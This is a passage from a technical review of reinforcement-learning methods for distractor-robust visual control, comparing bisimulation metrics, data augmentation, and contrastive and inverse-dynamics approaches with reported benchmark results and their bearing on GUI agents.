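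Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested this weakness on a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. They shrank the range of pole angles that earns a reward to 1% of its usual size. DBC failed even without distractors, while plain SAC, which has no bisimulation loss, solved the task. SAC also failed when they added random numbers to the observation as distractors.

The proposed remedy limits the length of the vectors to prevent the opposite failure, in which errors in the transition model make the distances grow without bound. It also adds a curiosity bonus that rewards the agent for reaching states its transition model predicts badly, so the rewards are no longer all zero. An optional loss makes the encoder keep whatever is needed to work out which action the agent took. With the limit and the bonus together, the agent solved the pole task despite the distractors. In a task where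 a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, DBC with the bonus but no limit was unstable and failed.

In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the collapse by changing the reward term. They train a network to predict a Gaussian distribution over rewards, and compare random draws from the predictions instead of observed rewards. Because the distribution always has some spread, the draws differ and the distances stay above 0. The agent also receives a bonus for moving towards states that are unusual according to the metric. In simulated robot manipulation with sparse rewards, the agent succeeded in 98.4% of attempts at one pushing task and 87.9% at pulling an object with a stick, more than with any other method they tested.

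However, random spread doesn't help the encoder learn which differences between states matter. If the predictor gives every state the same standard deviation σ, the expected difference between two draws is 2σ/√π for every pair, including two images of the same state. The spread prevents collapse, but the cart page and the empty-cart page would be no further apart than two copies of the cart page. The useful information probably comes from the predictor's training targets, which are rewards summed over several steps, so once the agent has found a reward, earlier states begin to differ as well.

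### How much does the metric contribute?

Most of these methods combine the metric loss with other training signals, so a good score doesn't show that the metric was responsible. To separate these contributions, Luo and colleagues compared DBC, a version of DBC with limited vector lengths, MICo, SimSR and RAP across 370 combinations of task and noise. In 230 of them, the agent received the robot's positions and velocities as numbers, mixed with random noise. In the other 140, it received images with backgrounds such as photographs, videos and random pixels.

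They also included two agents with no metric loss, plain SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP trains its encoder to predict the reward and the encoder's own next output from its current output and the action. Predicting its own next output is known as self-prediction.

DBC came last overall. SimSR did best when the observations were numbers, and RAP did best with images, but SAC and DeepMDP were competitive in both settings. RAP's success is weak evidence for the metric, because its published code gives the angle between representations a weight of one millionth. Luo and colleagues kept that weight and note that it almost disables metric learning.

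They also found that greyscale videos, the usual distractor in earlier papers on these methods, were barely harder than a clean background for SAC and DeepMDP. SAC's score also fell only slightly on greyscale videos it hadn't seen. A bisimulation method may therefore do well with greyscale videos even if the task doesn't require bisimulation. Coloured videos the agent had never seen were considerably harder.

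The most informative experiment concerns layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the encoder's output to a fixed average and spread. Luo and colleagues added it to each method on six tasks with numerical observations and strong noise. Averaging their results over the six tasks gives:

| Method | Metric loss | Mean return without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
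| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |
| DBC with limited vector lengths | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |

Without layer normalisation, SimSR far outperforms the other methods, but it already scales its vectors to length 1 and uses self-prediction. DeepMDP matches SimSR without any metric once it has both self-prediction and normalisation. When Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction from SimSR, its performance dropped sharply.

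Encoders that earn high returns could still differ in what they filter out, so Luo and colleagues also measured the denoising factor, which is 1 for a perfect encoder. They trained a separate encoder on data collected by a SAC agent, using one kind of loss at a time. The metric losses removed some noise, but less than self-prediction did. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't improve denoising further. MICo's factor stayed low, as one would expect from a metric that assigns a nonzero distance between identical states.

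This is strong evidence against the metric losses as implemented so far, but weaker evidence against bisimulation itself, because self-prediction and reward prediction also come from the definition of a bisimulation relation. They require the representation to determine the next reward and the next representation. Also requiring distances between vectors to take particular values seems to add little, and it slows training. On images, DBC's updates took about twice as long as SAC's, while DeepMDP's took 1.4 times as long as SAC's.

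The main experiment with separate encoders used random noise, which may favour self-prediction. An encoder that keeps unpredictable noise can't predict its own next output, so training pushes it to drop the noise. But a video's next frame is largely predictable, so an encoder could keep the whole video and still predict its own next output well.

### Prediction through a narrow channel

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents VIBES, a method that aims for the bisimulation relation directly instead of using distances. It builds on Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it. Dreamer's model learns partly by reconstructing images, and VIBES replaces the reconstruction.

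At each time step t, the encoder produces a representation zₜ from the observations and actions so far. The training objective adds up, over time,

log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ) + log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(zₜ | full history)

The reward term is high when the representation and the action are enough to predict the reward. The other two terms compare two predictions of the next representation. The model p predicts it from only the previous representation and action, while a second network q, the adversary, uses all earlier observations, representations and actions.

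If the encoder drops the speed of the walker's leg, the adversary can recover it from earlier images and predict the next representation better than p can. That gap lowers the objective, so training pushes the encoder to keep the speed. With an optimal adversary, the expected difference between the two terms is at most 0, and it reaches 0 only when the previous representation already contains everything in the history that helps the prediction.

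Freed and colleagues prove that a perfect optimum of this objective gives a bisimulation relation, if the networks can represent one. But an encoder that keeps the entire history, including the video, can also be a perfect optimum, because the objective penalises only missing information. This encoder corresponds to the trivial grouping in which every state has its own group.

A bottleneck pushes the encoder to discard information. The encoder produces a mean vector of 50 numbers, scales it to length 1, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. This limits how much information the representation can carry, so encoding details of the video leaves less room for the walker's posture. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this bottleneck. The noise also makes a perfect optimum unattainable in any task where the reward depends on the state, so the method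 can only approach the ideal described in the proof.

It works well. Freed and colleagues tested it on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, at the easy level, with videos, colour changes and camera movement all switched on. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the test videos had not appeared in training. The next best method, HRSSM, adds image masking and a bisimulation loss to a Dreamer-style model.

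| Method | Mean return over six tasks | Reacher-easy |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 | 360 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 |

The version without the adversary combines reward prediction, self-prediction and a normalised representation with limited capacity, which are close to the components that Luo and colleagues found to matter. This version already matches HRSSM. The adversary adds 95 points, and Freed and colleagues suggest that it helps most when the image hides part of the state, for example when a moving background obscures a limb.

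In Reacher-easy, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target that appears in a new place each time. Freed and colleagues think many methods fail here because they concentrate on what the agent's actions affect. The arm can't move the target, so these methods may discard the target's position, even though it determines the reward. VIBES has to keep the position because it has to predict the reward. Similarly, a GUI agent may need to read a price on a shop page even though it can't change it. VIBES and its version without the adversary were the only methods in the comparison to solve Reacher-easy. The comparison did not include RAP, which did very well on the same task in Luo and colleagues' study, but with four times as many training steps and different distractors.

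Results on Realistic ManiSkill, where a robot arm works in front of scanned indoor scenes, give less support for discarding the background. VIBES scored 562 on lifting a cube and 757 on turning a tap, while a DreamerV3 with about three times as many trained parameters scored 607 and 851. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with six training runs each and a higher DreamerV3 average on both tasks, that is weak evidence that the two perform equally well. However, DreamerV3 had the advantage of about twice as many interactions with the environment.

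Freed and colleagues then looked at which images each encoder places close together. For the cube task, 41% of an image's nearest neighbours in DreamerV3's representation showed the same room, compared with 8% for VIBES. An encoder that ignored the room would score about 1%, because there were 88 rooms. DreamerV3 therefore kept a lot of information about the background, yet it performed at least as well as VIBES. An agent with enough capacity can apparently succeed without an invariant representation if its policy learns to disregard the room. For a small model, leaving out the room seems to free capacity that the task needs.

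VIBES also depends on rewards. If every reward so far is 0, an encoder that maps all histories to one point predicts both the reward and its own next output perfectly, so the objective doesn't favor a more informative encoder. When the reward changes, Freed and colleagues say, the representation has to be learned again, because information that was useless for one task may be essential for another. This is a serious limitation for GUI agents, because their reward changes with every instruction. Goal-conditioned bisimulation addresses this problem by comparing state-goal pairs instead of states alone.

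## How does data augmentation make a control agent indifferent to its background?

Bisimulation uses rewards to determine which parts of an image matter, whereas data augmentation relies on the designer's knowledge. The designer chooses a change that should make no difference, such as a new background, applies it to training images, and trains the agent to treat the changed and unchanged images alike. The agent can then train entirely in a clean scene, because the changes supply the variety that the scene lacks.

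Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, give a condition for such a change. Let Q(s, a) be the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A transformation τ qualifies if, for every state and action,

Q(s, a) = Q(τ(s), a)

Data augmentation can be described as setting up a bisimulation relation between an image and its altered copy. The designer asserts this relation, so the agent doesn't have to discover it from rewards. That helps when rewards are rare, because the designer can declare the background irrelevant before the agent has earned any. But the agent may get no help with distractors the designer didn't think of, and it learns something false if the designer is wrong.

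### Moving the image by a few pixels

The early methods altered the agent's ordinary training data. Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced RAD in 2020, and Ilya Kostrikov, Denis Yarats and Rob Fergus introduced DrQ in the same year. Both can build on SAC. Its actor is the policy, and its critic is the network that estimates Q. For a stored step with image s, action a, reward r and next image s', the critic's estimate should match a target. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, the target is

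y = r + γ Q̄(s', a')

where a' is the actor's choice in s' and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The target therefore combines one real reward with the critic's own estimate of everything that follows.

RAD crops s and s' at random. DrQ shifts them by a few pixels and can average over several shifted copies. Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write both as one loss:

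average over M copies of s of [ Q(copy of s, a) − average of y over K copies of s' ]²

RAD uses one augmented copy of each image. In a test on a running walker, DrQ with two copies gave steadier targets, with a standard deviation of 0.225 compared with 0.321 for RAD.

Slightly shifting or cropping the image makes agents learn faster, even if the scene never changes. This does little to help an agent in a new scene, because shifting the image by four pixels leaves the same backdrop behind the walker.

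### Stronger changes

Shifts and crops of this size are weak augmentation. Strong augmentation changes the image much more. Random overlay, for example, blends each frame with an unrelated photograph, so at equal weights, a frame pixel of brightness 200 and a photograph pixel of brightness 100 become 150. Random convolution passes the frame through a network layer with random weights, which changes colours and textures but leaves shapes in place.

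Strong augmentation helps an agent handle new scenes, but it can also disrupt training. When Hansen and colleagues added random convolution to both early methods on the walking task, DrQ's return in its training scene fell from 892 to 560, and RAD's fell from 883 to 260.

SODA, which Hansen and Wang introduced along with their generalisation benchmark, trains the actor and critic only on images without strong augmentation. It also trains the encoder to give a strongly augmented image a representation close to that of the original. An encoder that gave every image the same representation would meet this requirement too, but SODA also trains the encoder on the critic's errors, which works against this collapse.

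### Why the target should stay clean

Hansen and colleagues' method, SVEA, uses strong augmentation to train the critic but never to compute the target.

Suppose the reward is 0.5, γ is 0.99, and the critic's value estimate for the next image is 50. The target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 50 = 50. Blending the next image with a photograph can change the estimate, because a half-trained critic hasn't learned to ignore photographs. The estimate might be 40 with one photograph and 60 with another, which would give targets of 40.1 and 59.9.

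The same stored step pushes the critic's estimate down on one occasion and up on the next. If both photographs are equally likely, the target has a variance of 9.9², or about 98, so even a critic that already predicts the correct value, 50, has an average squared error of about 98. The noise also affects later targets, because they come from a copy of the critic that was trained on the noisy ones.

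A shift of a few pixels might only change the estimate to 49 or 51. The variance would then be about 1, so weak augmentation of the target does little harm. DrQ could halve the variance of 98 by averaging over two photographs, but extra copies take more computation. With random convolution, DrQ needed about six times as much computing time as SVEA to learn as much from the same number of frames.

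SVEA computes y from the clean next image and fits the critic to it twice:

loss = ½ [Q(s, a) − y]² + ½ [Q(τ(s), a) − y]²

The first term uses the clean current image, and the second uses a strongly altered copy of it. "Clean" images in these experiments still have random shifts of up to four pixels. The actor trains only on clean images but shares the critic's encoder, so it should benefit from whatever the encoder learns to ignore. Across six strong augmentations and five tasks, SVEA learned faster than DrQ with the same augmentation in 27 of 30 cases.

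The clean target may not deserve most of the credit for this stability. Hansen and colleagues also varied the two ingredients separately on the walking task, with random convolution:

| Images the critic learns from | Training return, clean target | Training return, augmented target |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and altered | 833 | 872 |
| Altered only | 596 | 560 |

Using clean images alongside augmented ones raised the training return by more than 200 points with either target, while the choice of target barely affected it. The clean target seemed to help when the colours were new, where the agent using both kinds of image scored 760 with a clean target and 605 with an augmented one. This difference is uncertain, because each version had only five runs and the standard deviations were close to 150.

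Hu and colleagues also question whether variance explains the problem. When they used random convolution in the target, the variance didn't grow much, but the trained critic had a much larger bias, or systematic error. They suggest that because random convolution has infinitely many variants, while random shift has a limited number, the critic needs more updates to learn to treat them all alike. Extra updates did reduce the problem. A clean target avoids it under either explanation, because the critic never computes its targets from augmented images it hasn't yet learned to evaluate.

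### Results on video backgrounds

For five tasks from Hansen and Wang's benchmark, Hansen and colleagues report returns that average as follows:

| Method and augmentation | New colours | Video in the sky only | Video replacing the whole background |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD, random crop | 568 | 521 | 106 |
| DrQ, random shift | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| SODA, random overlay | 826 | 810 | 442 |
| SVEA, random overlay | 889 | 848 | 468 |
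| SVEA, random convolution | 895 | 687 | Not reported |

The two methods with only weak augmentation nearly fail when a video replaces the whole background. SODA and SVEA do far better, with similar scores. The choice of augmentation matters more than the choice between these two methods. SVEA handles new colours equally well with random convolution or overlays, but on sky videos it scores 161 points lower with random convolution than with overlays. Random convolution recolours the scene without adding anything new to it. Performance therefore depends heavily on the designer's guess about what might change.

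Strong augmentation seems to matter even more for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. With a small transformer as the encoder, DrQ, which doesn't use strong augmentation, scored 920 on the walking task in the training scene but 94 in new colours. SVEA, which does use it, scored 918 and 877.

Hu and colleagues added two penalties to SVEA. The first discourages the actor from assigning different action probabilities to two altered copies of the same image. The second, which they adapted from computer vision and call tangent prop, grows when the critic's estimate changes with the strength of the alteration. On videos that replace the whole background, their method averaged 547 over the same five tasks, while SVEA averaged 475 in their own runs. The penalties also reduced the standard deviation of the targets, from 0.936 to 0.530 on the walking task.

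### Rotated and shifted images

SVEA's actor never trains on strongly altered images, so it depends on the encoder to remove the alteration first. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) explains why the encoder may not do so.

The encoder is usually a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It can learn to produce the same output when the walker is recoloured, but its output changes when the walker is rotated, so the actor receives a representation unlike anything in its training. A colour change can also reach the actor. SVEA's loss only requires the critic's final estimate to stay the same, so the critic's later layers may learn to disregard the colour while the encoder still passes it on. The actor has its own later layers, so it doesn't benefit from what the critic's later layers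 learn.

Their recipe, SADA, therefore trains the actor on altered images as well. For an altered image, the actor minimises

−Q(s, π(τ(s)))

where π(τ(s)) is the action it picks. The actor sees the altered image, but the critic judges the action using the clean one, so its judgement is more reliable. The actor trains on clean images in the same way, and the critic trains much as in SVEA.

Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents on six tasks with a mixture of random convolution, overlays, rotations of up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to 16 pixels. They report these average returns in altered scenes:

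| Method | Rotations and shifts | Colours and videos |
|---|---|---|
| SADA | 690 | 658 |
| SADA without augmentation for the critic | 655 | 432 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 |
| DrQ with the same augmentations | 217 | 246 |
| DrQ with random shift only | 184 | 322 |

Augmenting the actor's images is almost enough for rotations and shifts. For colours and videos, the critic needs augmented images too.

Training with a wider range of augmentations may reduce performance. When a video replaced the whole background, SVEA trained with the wider range averaged 326 in this study on the five tasks Hansen and colleagues used. In their tests, SVEA trained with overlays alone averaged 468. The two studies differ in training length and other settings, so the wider range may not explain the whole drop. SADA averaged 513 on the same tasks, which suggests that a better training recipe can recover much of the lost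 performance.

### Consistency in a world model

Some agents plan with a world model, a learned model of how their representation will change after each action. TD-MPC2 uses such a model to simulate sequences of actions a few steps ahead, then carries out the first action of the best sequence. A distractor can distort the agent's representation of the current image, and that error can then grow as the model predicts further ahead. If each predicted step enlarged the error by 20%, three steps would enlarge it by 73%.

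Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, address both problems. Their method, VIGOR, adds three things to TD-MPC2:

1. **A split batch.** Every training image gets a small random shift. Half of the samples also get an overlay with a photograph.
2. **Consistent predictions.** Starting from this mixed batch, the world model predicts the representations of the next few images. The loss compares each prediction with the encoder's actual output for the next image, to which only a small shift has been applied.
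3. **Consistent encodings.** A second loss pulls the representation of an image with an overlay towards that of the same image without one. Park and colleagues adapted this loss from SODA.

For a single step, the prediction loss is

‖ d(z, a) − z'ʷᵉᵃᵏ ‖²

where z is the representation of the possibly overlaid image, d is the world model's prediction, and z'ʷᵉᵃᵏ is the representation of the weakly augmented next image. As in SVEA, the strong change affects the input but never the target. The program also treats the target as fixed, so training moves the prediction towards the target and not the reverse.

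The agents trained in clean scenes and were then tested, with no further training, on seven kinds of distraction: changes to the agent's colour, the background's colour, the camera's position, the light's position and the light's colour, as well as background videos and a moving light. Each had an easy and a hard version. The tests also included robot-arm tasks from the simulator Robosuite, whose test scenes combine several of these changes.

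| Method | Mean return, six control tasks | Mean return, four robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR on TD-MPC2 | 778 | 132 |
| VIGOR on DreamerV3 | 768 | 98 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| HRSSM | 663 | 45 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |

SRM is an earlier augmentation method that removes random bands of spatial frequencies from the image. VIGOR beats it by only 3.4% on the control tasks but by 43.6% on the robot-arm tasks. Some of VIGOR's robot-arm scores are still low, though. It averaged 35 on lifting a cube and 16 on fitting a nut onto a peg, compared with 333 on putting a peg in a hole. VIGOR's improvement over TD-MPC2 is clearer, and the two need about the same number of interactions to learn.

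HRSSM, the bisimulation method that came closest to VIBES in the Distracting Control Suite, does worse than SVEA here. The test may put HRSSM at a disadvantage because its agents train without distractors, and an agent can't learn much from a bisimulation loss about ignoring videos that are absent from its training scene. In the earlier comparison, agents trained with distractors present.

Park and colleagues removed parts of VIGOR on two tasks from each benchmark. Without the prediction loss, it kept 89% of its score on the control tasks but only 46% on the robot arms. Without the encoding loss, it kept 93% on the control tasks and 88% on the robot arms. The split batch did better on both benchmarks than applying only weak or only strong augmentation to every image. On the control tasks, weak augmentation alone kept 83% of the score, while strong augmentation alone kept 48%. On the robot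 arms, where the test scenes differ more from the training scene, strong augmentation alone kept 62%, compared with 47% for weak augmentation alone.

The VIGOR paper concludes that the robustness comes from consistent representations rather than the particular augmentation, since VIGOR also does well overall with random convolution or SRM's frequency masking. The detailed results only partly support this. With random convolution, VIGOR handles new colours well, but its performance drops sharply on background videos, much as SVEA's did. With overlays, VIGOR is the best method or close to it on every kind of distraction except background video.

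No method in the comparison stayed reliable when the camera rotated around the scene. None had been trained with such camera rotations, but SADA's success with rotated images doesn't mean that adding them to training would be enough. Rotating a flat image keeps all its shapes, while rotating the camera around the scene changes the perspective, can hide a limb and may leave the agent out of view.

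### When a change is safe to train on

All of these methods rely on the augmentation preserving the value of every action. A designer can't check this directly, because the true values are unknown until someone has solved the task. Instead, the designer has to understand what the task depends on.

For example, Hansen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach a red mark. Random convolution changes the mark's colour, but there is only one mark, so the right movement stays the same. In altered scenes, SVEA with random convolution succeeded in 89% of attempts, and DrQ with random shift succeeded in 60%. If the arm also had to avoid a blue mark, the same augmentation would no longer preserve the right movement, because the colour would determine where the arm should go.

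An alteration also fails if it makes one situation look like another. The mirror image of a pole leaning left is an ordinary picture of a pole leaning right, which needs a push in the opposite direction. An agent that trains on mirrored images with the original actions therefore learns to push the wrong way. But the designer knows exactly how the right action changes and can reverse the push along with the image:

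Q(s, a) = Q(mirror(s), −a)

The augmentation then teaches equivariance instead of invariance, which is what a GUI agent needs when an augmentation moves the contents of a screenshot.

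## How do contrastive and causal methods find what matters?

Data augmentation covers only the changes that the designer thought to make. Contrastive methods instead train the encoder on which observations belong together and which do not, and it learns the features that distinguish them. Causal methods compare several environments and keep the relations that hold in all of them. The designer still has to choose which observations to pair or which environments to compare, and that choice largely determines what the agent ignores.

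### Two crops of one image

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, introduced a simple contrastive method for control. CURL takes a stack of three consecutive frames, each 100 by 100 pixels, and cuts two random 84 by 84 squares from it. One crop is the anchor and the other is its positive, the crop it should match. Crops of other images in the batch are the negatives. The encoder turns the anchor into a vector q, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the others into vectors k. The loss is

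L = −log [ exp(s(q, k₊)) / ( exp(s(q, k₊)) + Σᵢ exp(s(q, kᵢ)) ) ]

where k₊ is the positive, the kᵢ are the negatives, and s(q, k) = qᵀWk is a similarity score with a learned matrix W. The fraction is the probability of picking the right match. If the positive scores 2 and two negatives score 0, the probability is 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If one of the negatives also scores 2, the probability drops to 0.47 and the loss rises to 0.76. Training therefore pulls the two crops together and pushes other images away.

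CURL trains this loss alongside SAC. After 500,000 steps on six clean control tasks, its average return was 846, compared with 216 for SAC trained on images and 902 for SAC with direct access to the robot's state. Some of this gain may come from cropping, because CURL's actor and critic also train on cropped images.

If each episode has its own background video, the two crops of an image show almost the same piece of video, while most other images in the batch show different videos. An encoder could then find the right match almost every time by representing only the background and not the walker. This shortcut doesn't exist in a clean scene, because every image has the same background.

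CURL's pairs therefore train the encoder to ignore where the crop was cut, but not to ignore a video in the background. Pasting a different photograph behind each crop would keep the encoder from matching crops by their shared background, but the designer would again have to specify the distractor in advance.

### Two states that call for the same action

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, choose pairs by what the agent should do. Their distance between two states has the same form as a bisimulation metric, but it compares the best actions instead of the rewards:

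d(x, y) = D(π\*(x), π\*(y)) + γ W(P\*(· | x), P\*(· | y))

Here π\* is the optimal policy, D measures how much its actions differ between the two states, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions under that policy.

One test task is a simple game in which the agent moves right and has to jump at exactly the right distance from an obstacle. Suppose D is 0 for equal actions and 1 for different ones, and γ is 0.9. Two states that are both three steps before the jump have a distance of 0, even if the obstacles are in different places. If one state is three steps before the jump and the other is five, the actions differ after three steps and again after five, so the distance is 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ = 1.32.

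For each state in one environment, the positive is the nearest state in another environment, and the remaining states there are negatives. The loss gives little weight to negatives that require nearly the same behaviour as the first state, so training barely pushes them away from it. Agarwal and colleagues call the resulting representations policy similarity embeddings.

The agents trained on 18 versions of the jumping game and were tested on 268 others, with new obstacle positions and floor heights. All the agents below also trained with random convolution.

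| Added to random convolution | Unseen versions solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.7% |
| Bisimulation distance, fitted directly | 41.4% |
| Bisimulation distance, contrastive loss | 23.1% |
| Policy similarity, fitted directly | 17.5% |
| Policy similarity, contrastive loss | 87.0% |

Policy similarity and a contrastive loss help only when used together. With the same loss, bisimulation grouped states that were equally far from the start. Those states need different actions when the obstacles are in different places, so the encoder learned the wrong invariance.

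Agarwal and colleagues then coloured the obstacles and required the agent to jump over red ones and run into green ones. Random convolution hurt performance because it taught the agent to disregard colour, while policy similarity embeddings still helped. The designer didn't have to know that colour had become relevant, because the embeddings separated red and green states by their correct actions.

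They also tested the method on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with two background videos in training and 30 new ones in testing. Adding the embeddings raised DrQ's average score from 679 to 739 and helped on every task. Both versions started from the same pretrained policies.

The method needs a reasonable policy before it can choose its pairs. In the jumping game, it worked almost as well when the policy behind the distances took the wrong action 40% of the time. A GUI agent could get its policy from recorded demonstrations, but its actions would need a different comparison. For continuous actions, Agarwal and colleagues subtract one action from the other. By that measure, clicking a Buy button at height 420 is 80 pixels away from clicking the same button at height 500, although the behaviour is the same. A version for screens would have to compare the elements clicked instead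 of the click coordinates.

### Predicting the agent's own action

Inverse dynamics needs neither rewards nor a good policy. A network receives the representations of two successive observations and predicts the action the agent took between them. If the walker's left leg swings forward, the change in the leg is evidence about the joint commands, but the change in the background video isn't, because the video plays the same way whatever the agent does.

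The exogenous block MDP, with its task state s and separately evolving noise n, makes this exact. Suppose the policy depends only on s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action a given both states and both noise values is

π(a | s) p(s' | s, a) p(n' | n) / Σ_b π(b | s) p(s' | s, b) p(n' | n)

The factor p(n' | n) cancels, so an encoder can drop the video without making the action harder to predict. But if the policy reacts to the video, π also depends on n, and the video helps predict the action. So if an agent has already learned to follow a distractor, training can lead its encoder to keep that distractor.

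Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, use inverse dynamics to decide which parts of an image enter a world model. Their method, TaskSense, adds a filter to DreamerV3:

1. A small network looks at the model's previous internal state and gives each cell of an 8 by 8 grid a probability of being kept.
2. During training, the program draws a random mask from these probabilities and dims the parts of the image outside it.
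3. The encoder receives the masked image along with the mask, and the decoder reconstructs only the masked image.
4. A penalty discourages keeping many cells, while the inverse dynamics loss discourages hiding whatever reveals the action.

Without the inverse dynamics loss, the model could satisfy the penalty by hiding almost everything. When Islam and Huber removed that loss, the mask spread out and returns fell substantially. With the loss, the mask selected the simulated cheetah's legs and left out most of its torso.

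They trained each agent for 500,000 steps, with five runs per task:

| Task | Clean: TaskSense | Clean: DreamerV3 | Distractors: TaskSense | Distractors: DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Cheetah Run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| Hopper Hop | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walker Walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| Walker Run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
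| Mean | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

TaskSense gains 23% over DreamerV3 with distractors but loses 9% on clean tasks. Islam and Huber say it matches DreamerV3 on nearly all clean tasks, but that summary omits large losses on the two fastest running tasks. With distractors, TaskSense and DreamerV3 both nearly fail on Cartpole Swingup and Hopper Hop, so the filter doesn't help on tasks that distractors make unlearnable for DreamerV3.

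For the distractors, Islam and Huber drew a random background frame at every step instead of playing the videos in order. This makes the background harder to model, but it also means nothing in the background stays consistent over time.

### A steady background

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of background. Its method, StarWM, also builds on DreamerV3 and uses an attention module to select parts of the image, which go to the world model. The rest goes through a separate channel that helps reconstruct the image but plays no part in planning.

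An inverse dynamics loss and a contrastive loss train the attention. The contrastive loss uses two consecutive frames as the positive pair and a random frame from the batch as the negative. Zhang and colleagues prevent the reconstruction error from adjusting the attention, because most of the image is background and reconstruction would pull the attention towards it. When they let the reconstruction error and the world model's own losses adjust the attention, the return on Walker Walk with random background frames fell from 873 to 181, and the attention spread almost evenly over the image.

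Random frames from the batch mostly come from other episodes, so the contrastive loss favours anything that stays much the same within an episode and differs between episodes. When background frames are random, the walker fits that description better than the background. When the background is a video played in order, it fits too, so the attention could settle on either the walker or the video.

The effect appears in average returns over six tasks. The comparison includes R2-Dreamer, which drops image reconstruction and trains its representation to contain little redundancy.

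| Method | Clean | Random frames | Video in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 826 | 247 | 165 |
| R2-Dreamer | Not reported | 140 | 574 |
| StarWM | 794 | 472 | 437 |
| StarWM with reward prediction | Not reported | 542 | 538 |

Agents trained three times as long on the ordered videos as on the random frames, so scores aren't directly comparable between the two columns, but the methods can be ranked within each. R2-Dreamer is best on ordered videos and worst on random frames. Success with one kind of background is therefore weak evidence of success with the other, and TaskSense has results only for random frames. Like TaskSense, StarWM does slightly worse than DreamerV3 on clean tasks. StarWM's gap comes mainly from Cheetah Run, where it scores 763 and DreamerV3 scores 895.

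Removing the contrastive loss hurt StarWM on random frames but slightly helped it on ordered videos. Zhang and colleagues conclude that observations cannot determine whether a predictable background matters. A designer who gives the contrastive loss a high weight assumes that steady content is relevant.

Web pages mostly resemble the ordered video. A shop's logo, menu and newsletter banner stay in place for a whole session and differ from those of other shops, so this loss would favour keeping them.

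### Relevant facts that the agent can't change

Inverse dynamics identifies what the agent controls, which is not the same as what matters. Islam and Huber acknowledge that they treat the two as interchangeable. The arm in Reacher can't move its target, so training an encoder only on inverse dynamics gives it no incentive to retain information about the target, unlike VIBES, which had to predict rewards.

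StarWM's results on Reacher depend on whether its contrastive loss happens to preserve the target:

| Method | Random frames | Video in order |
|---|---|---|
| StarWM | 690 | 391 |
| StarWM with reward prediction | 657 | 789 |
| DreamerV3 | 450 | 881 |
| R2-Dreamer | 66 | 947 |

The target stays still within an episode and moves between episodes, so its position identifies the episode. The contrastive loss therefore favours the target when the background is random. A background video played in order identifies the episode just as well, and StarWM then tends to lose the target. Filtering did more harm here than the distractor it was meant to remove, since plain DreamerV3, which tries to reconstruct everything, scores more than twice as high as StarWM.

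Zhang and colleagues confirmed this explanation in a simpler environment, where a second shape stayed in place throughout each episode whatever the agent did. The representation accounted for about 80% of the variation in the shape's position with random backgrounds, but at most 13% with ordered videos.

A ball that has to land in a cup is harder still, because it isn't constant within an episode and the agent moves it only indirectly. StarWM scored about 100 with either background. Adding reward prediction raised the score to about 300, still far below StarWM's 948 on the clean task.

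On a web page, an encoder trained on inverse dynamics can discard a fact the GUI agent needs and keep a distractor. Suppose the instruction is "buy the laptop if it arrives by Friday". The encoder could drop the delivery date because no click changes it. It would probably keep an advertisement that opens when the agent clicks it, because the opened advertisement reveals where the click landed.

Slow pages would cause another problem. Zhang and colleagues delayed each action's effect by one step in their simple environment, so two successive frames no longer showed what the action had done. The share of attention on the relevant object fell from 85% to 44%. It recovered to 82% when they compared the frames just before and after the delayed effect. They knew the length of the delay, but web page loading times vary.

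### Features from a pretrained network

Another option is to use the representation from a network already trained on many photographs. *GIRL* (Hiremath, 2026) adds features from DINOv2, a frozen image network, to a world model similar to DreamerV3. These features should change little when the background changes but respond strongly when the robot changes its posture. GIRL outscored DreamerV3 by 0.10 on clean tasks and by 0.22 when each episode had a new photograph behind the robot, on a scale where 1 is expert performance.

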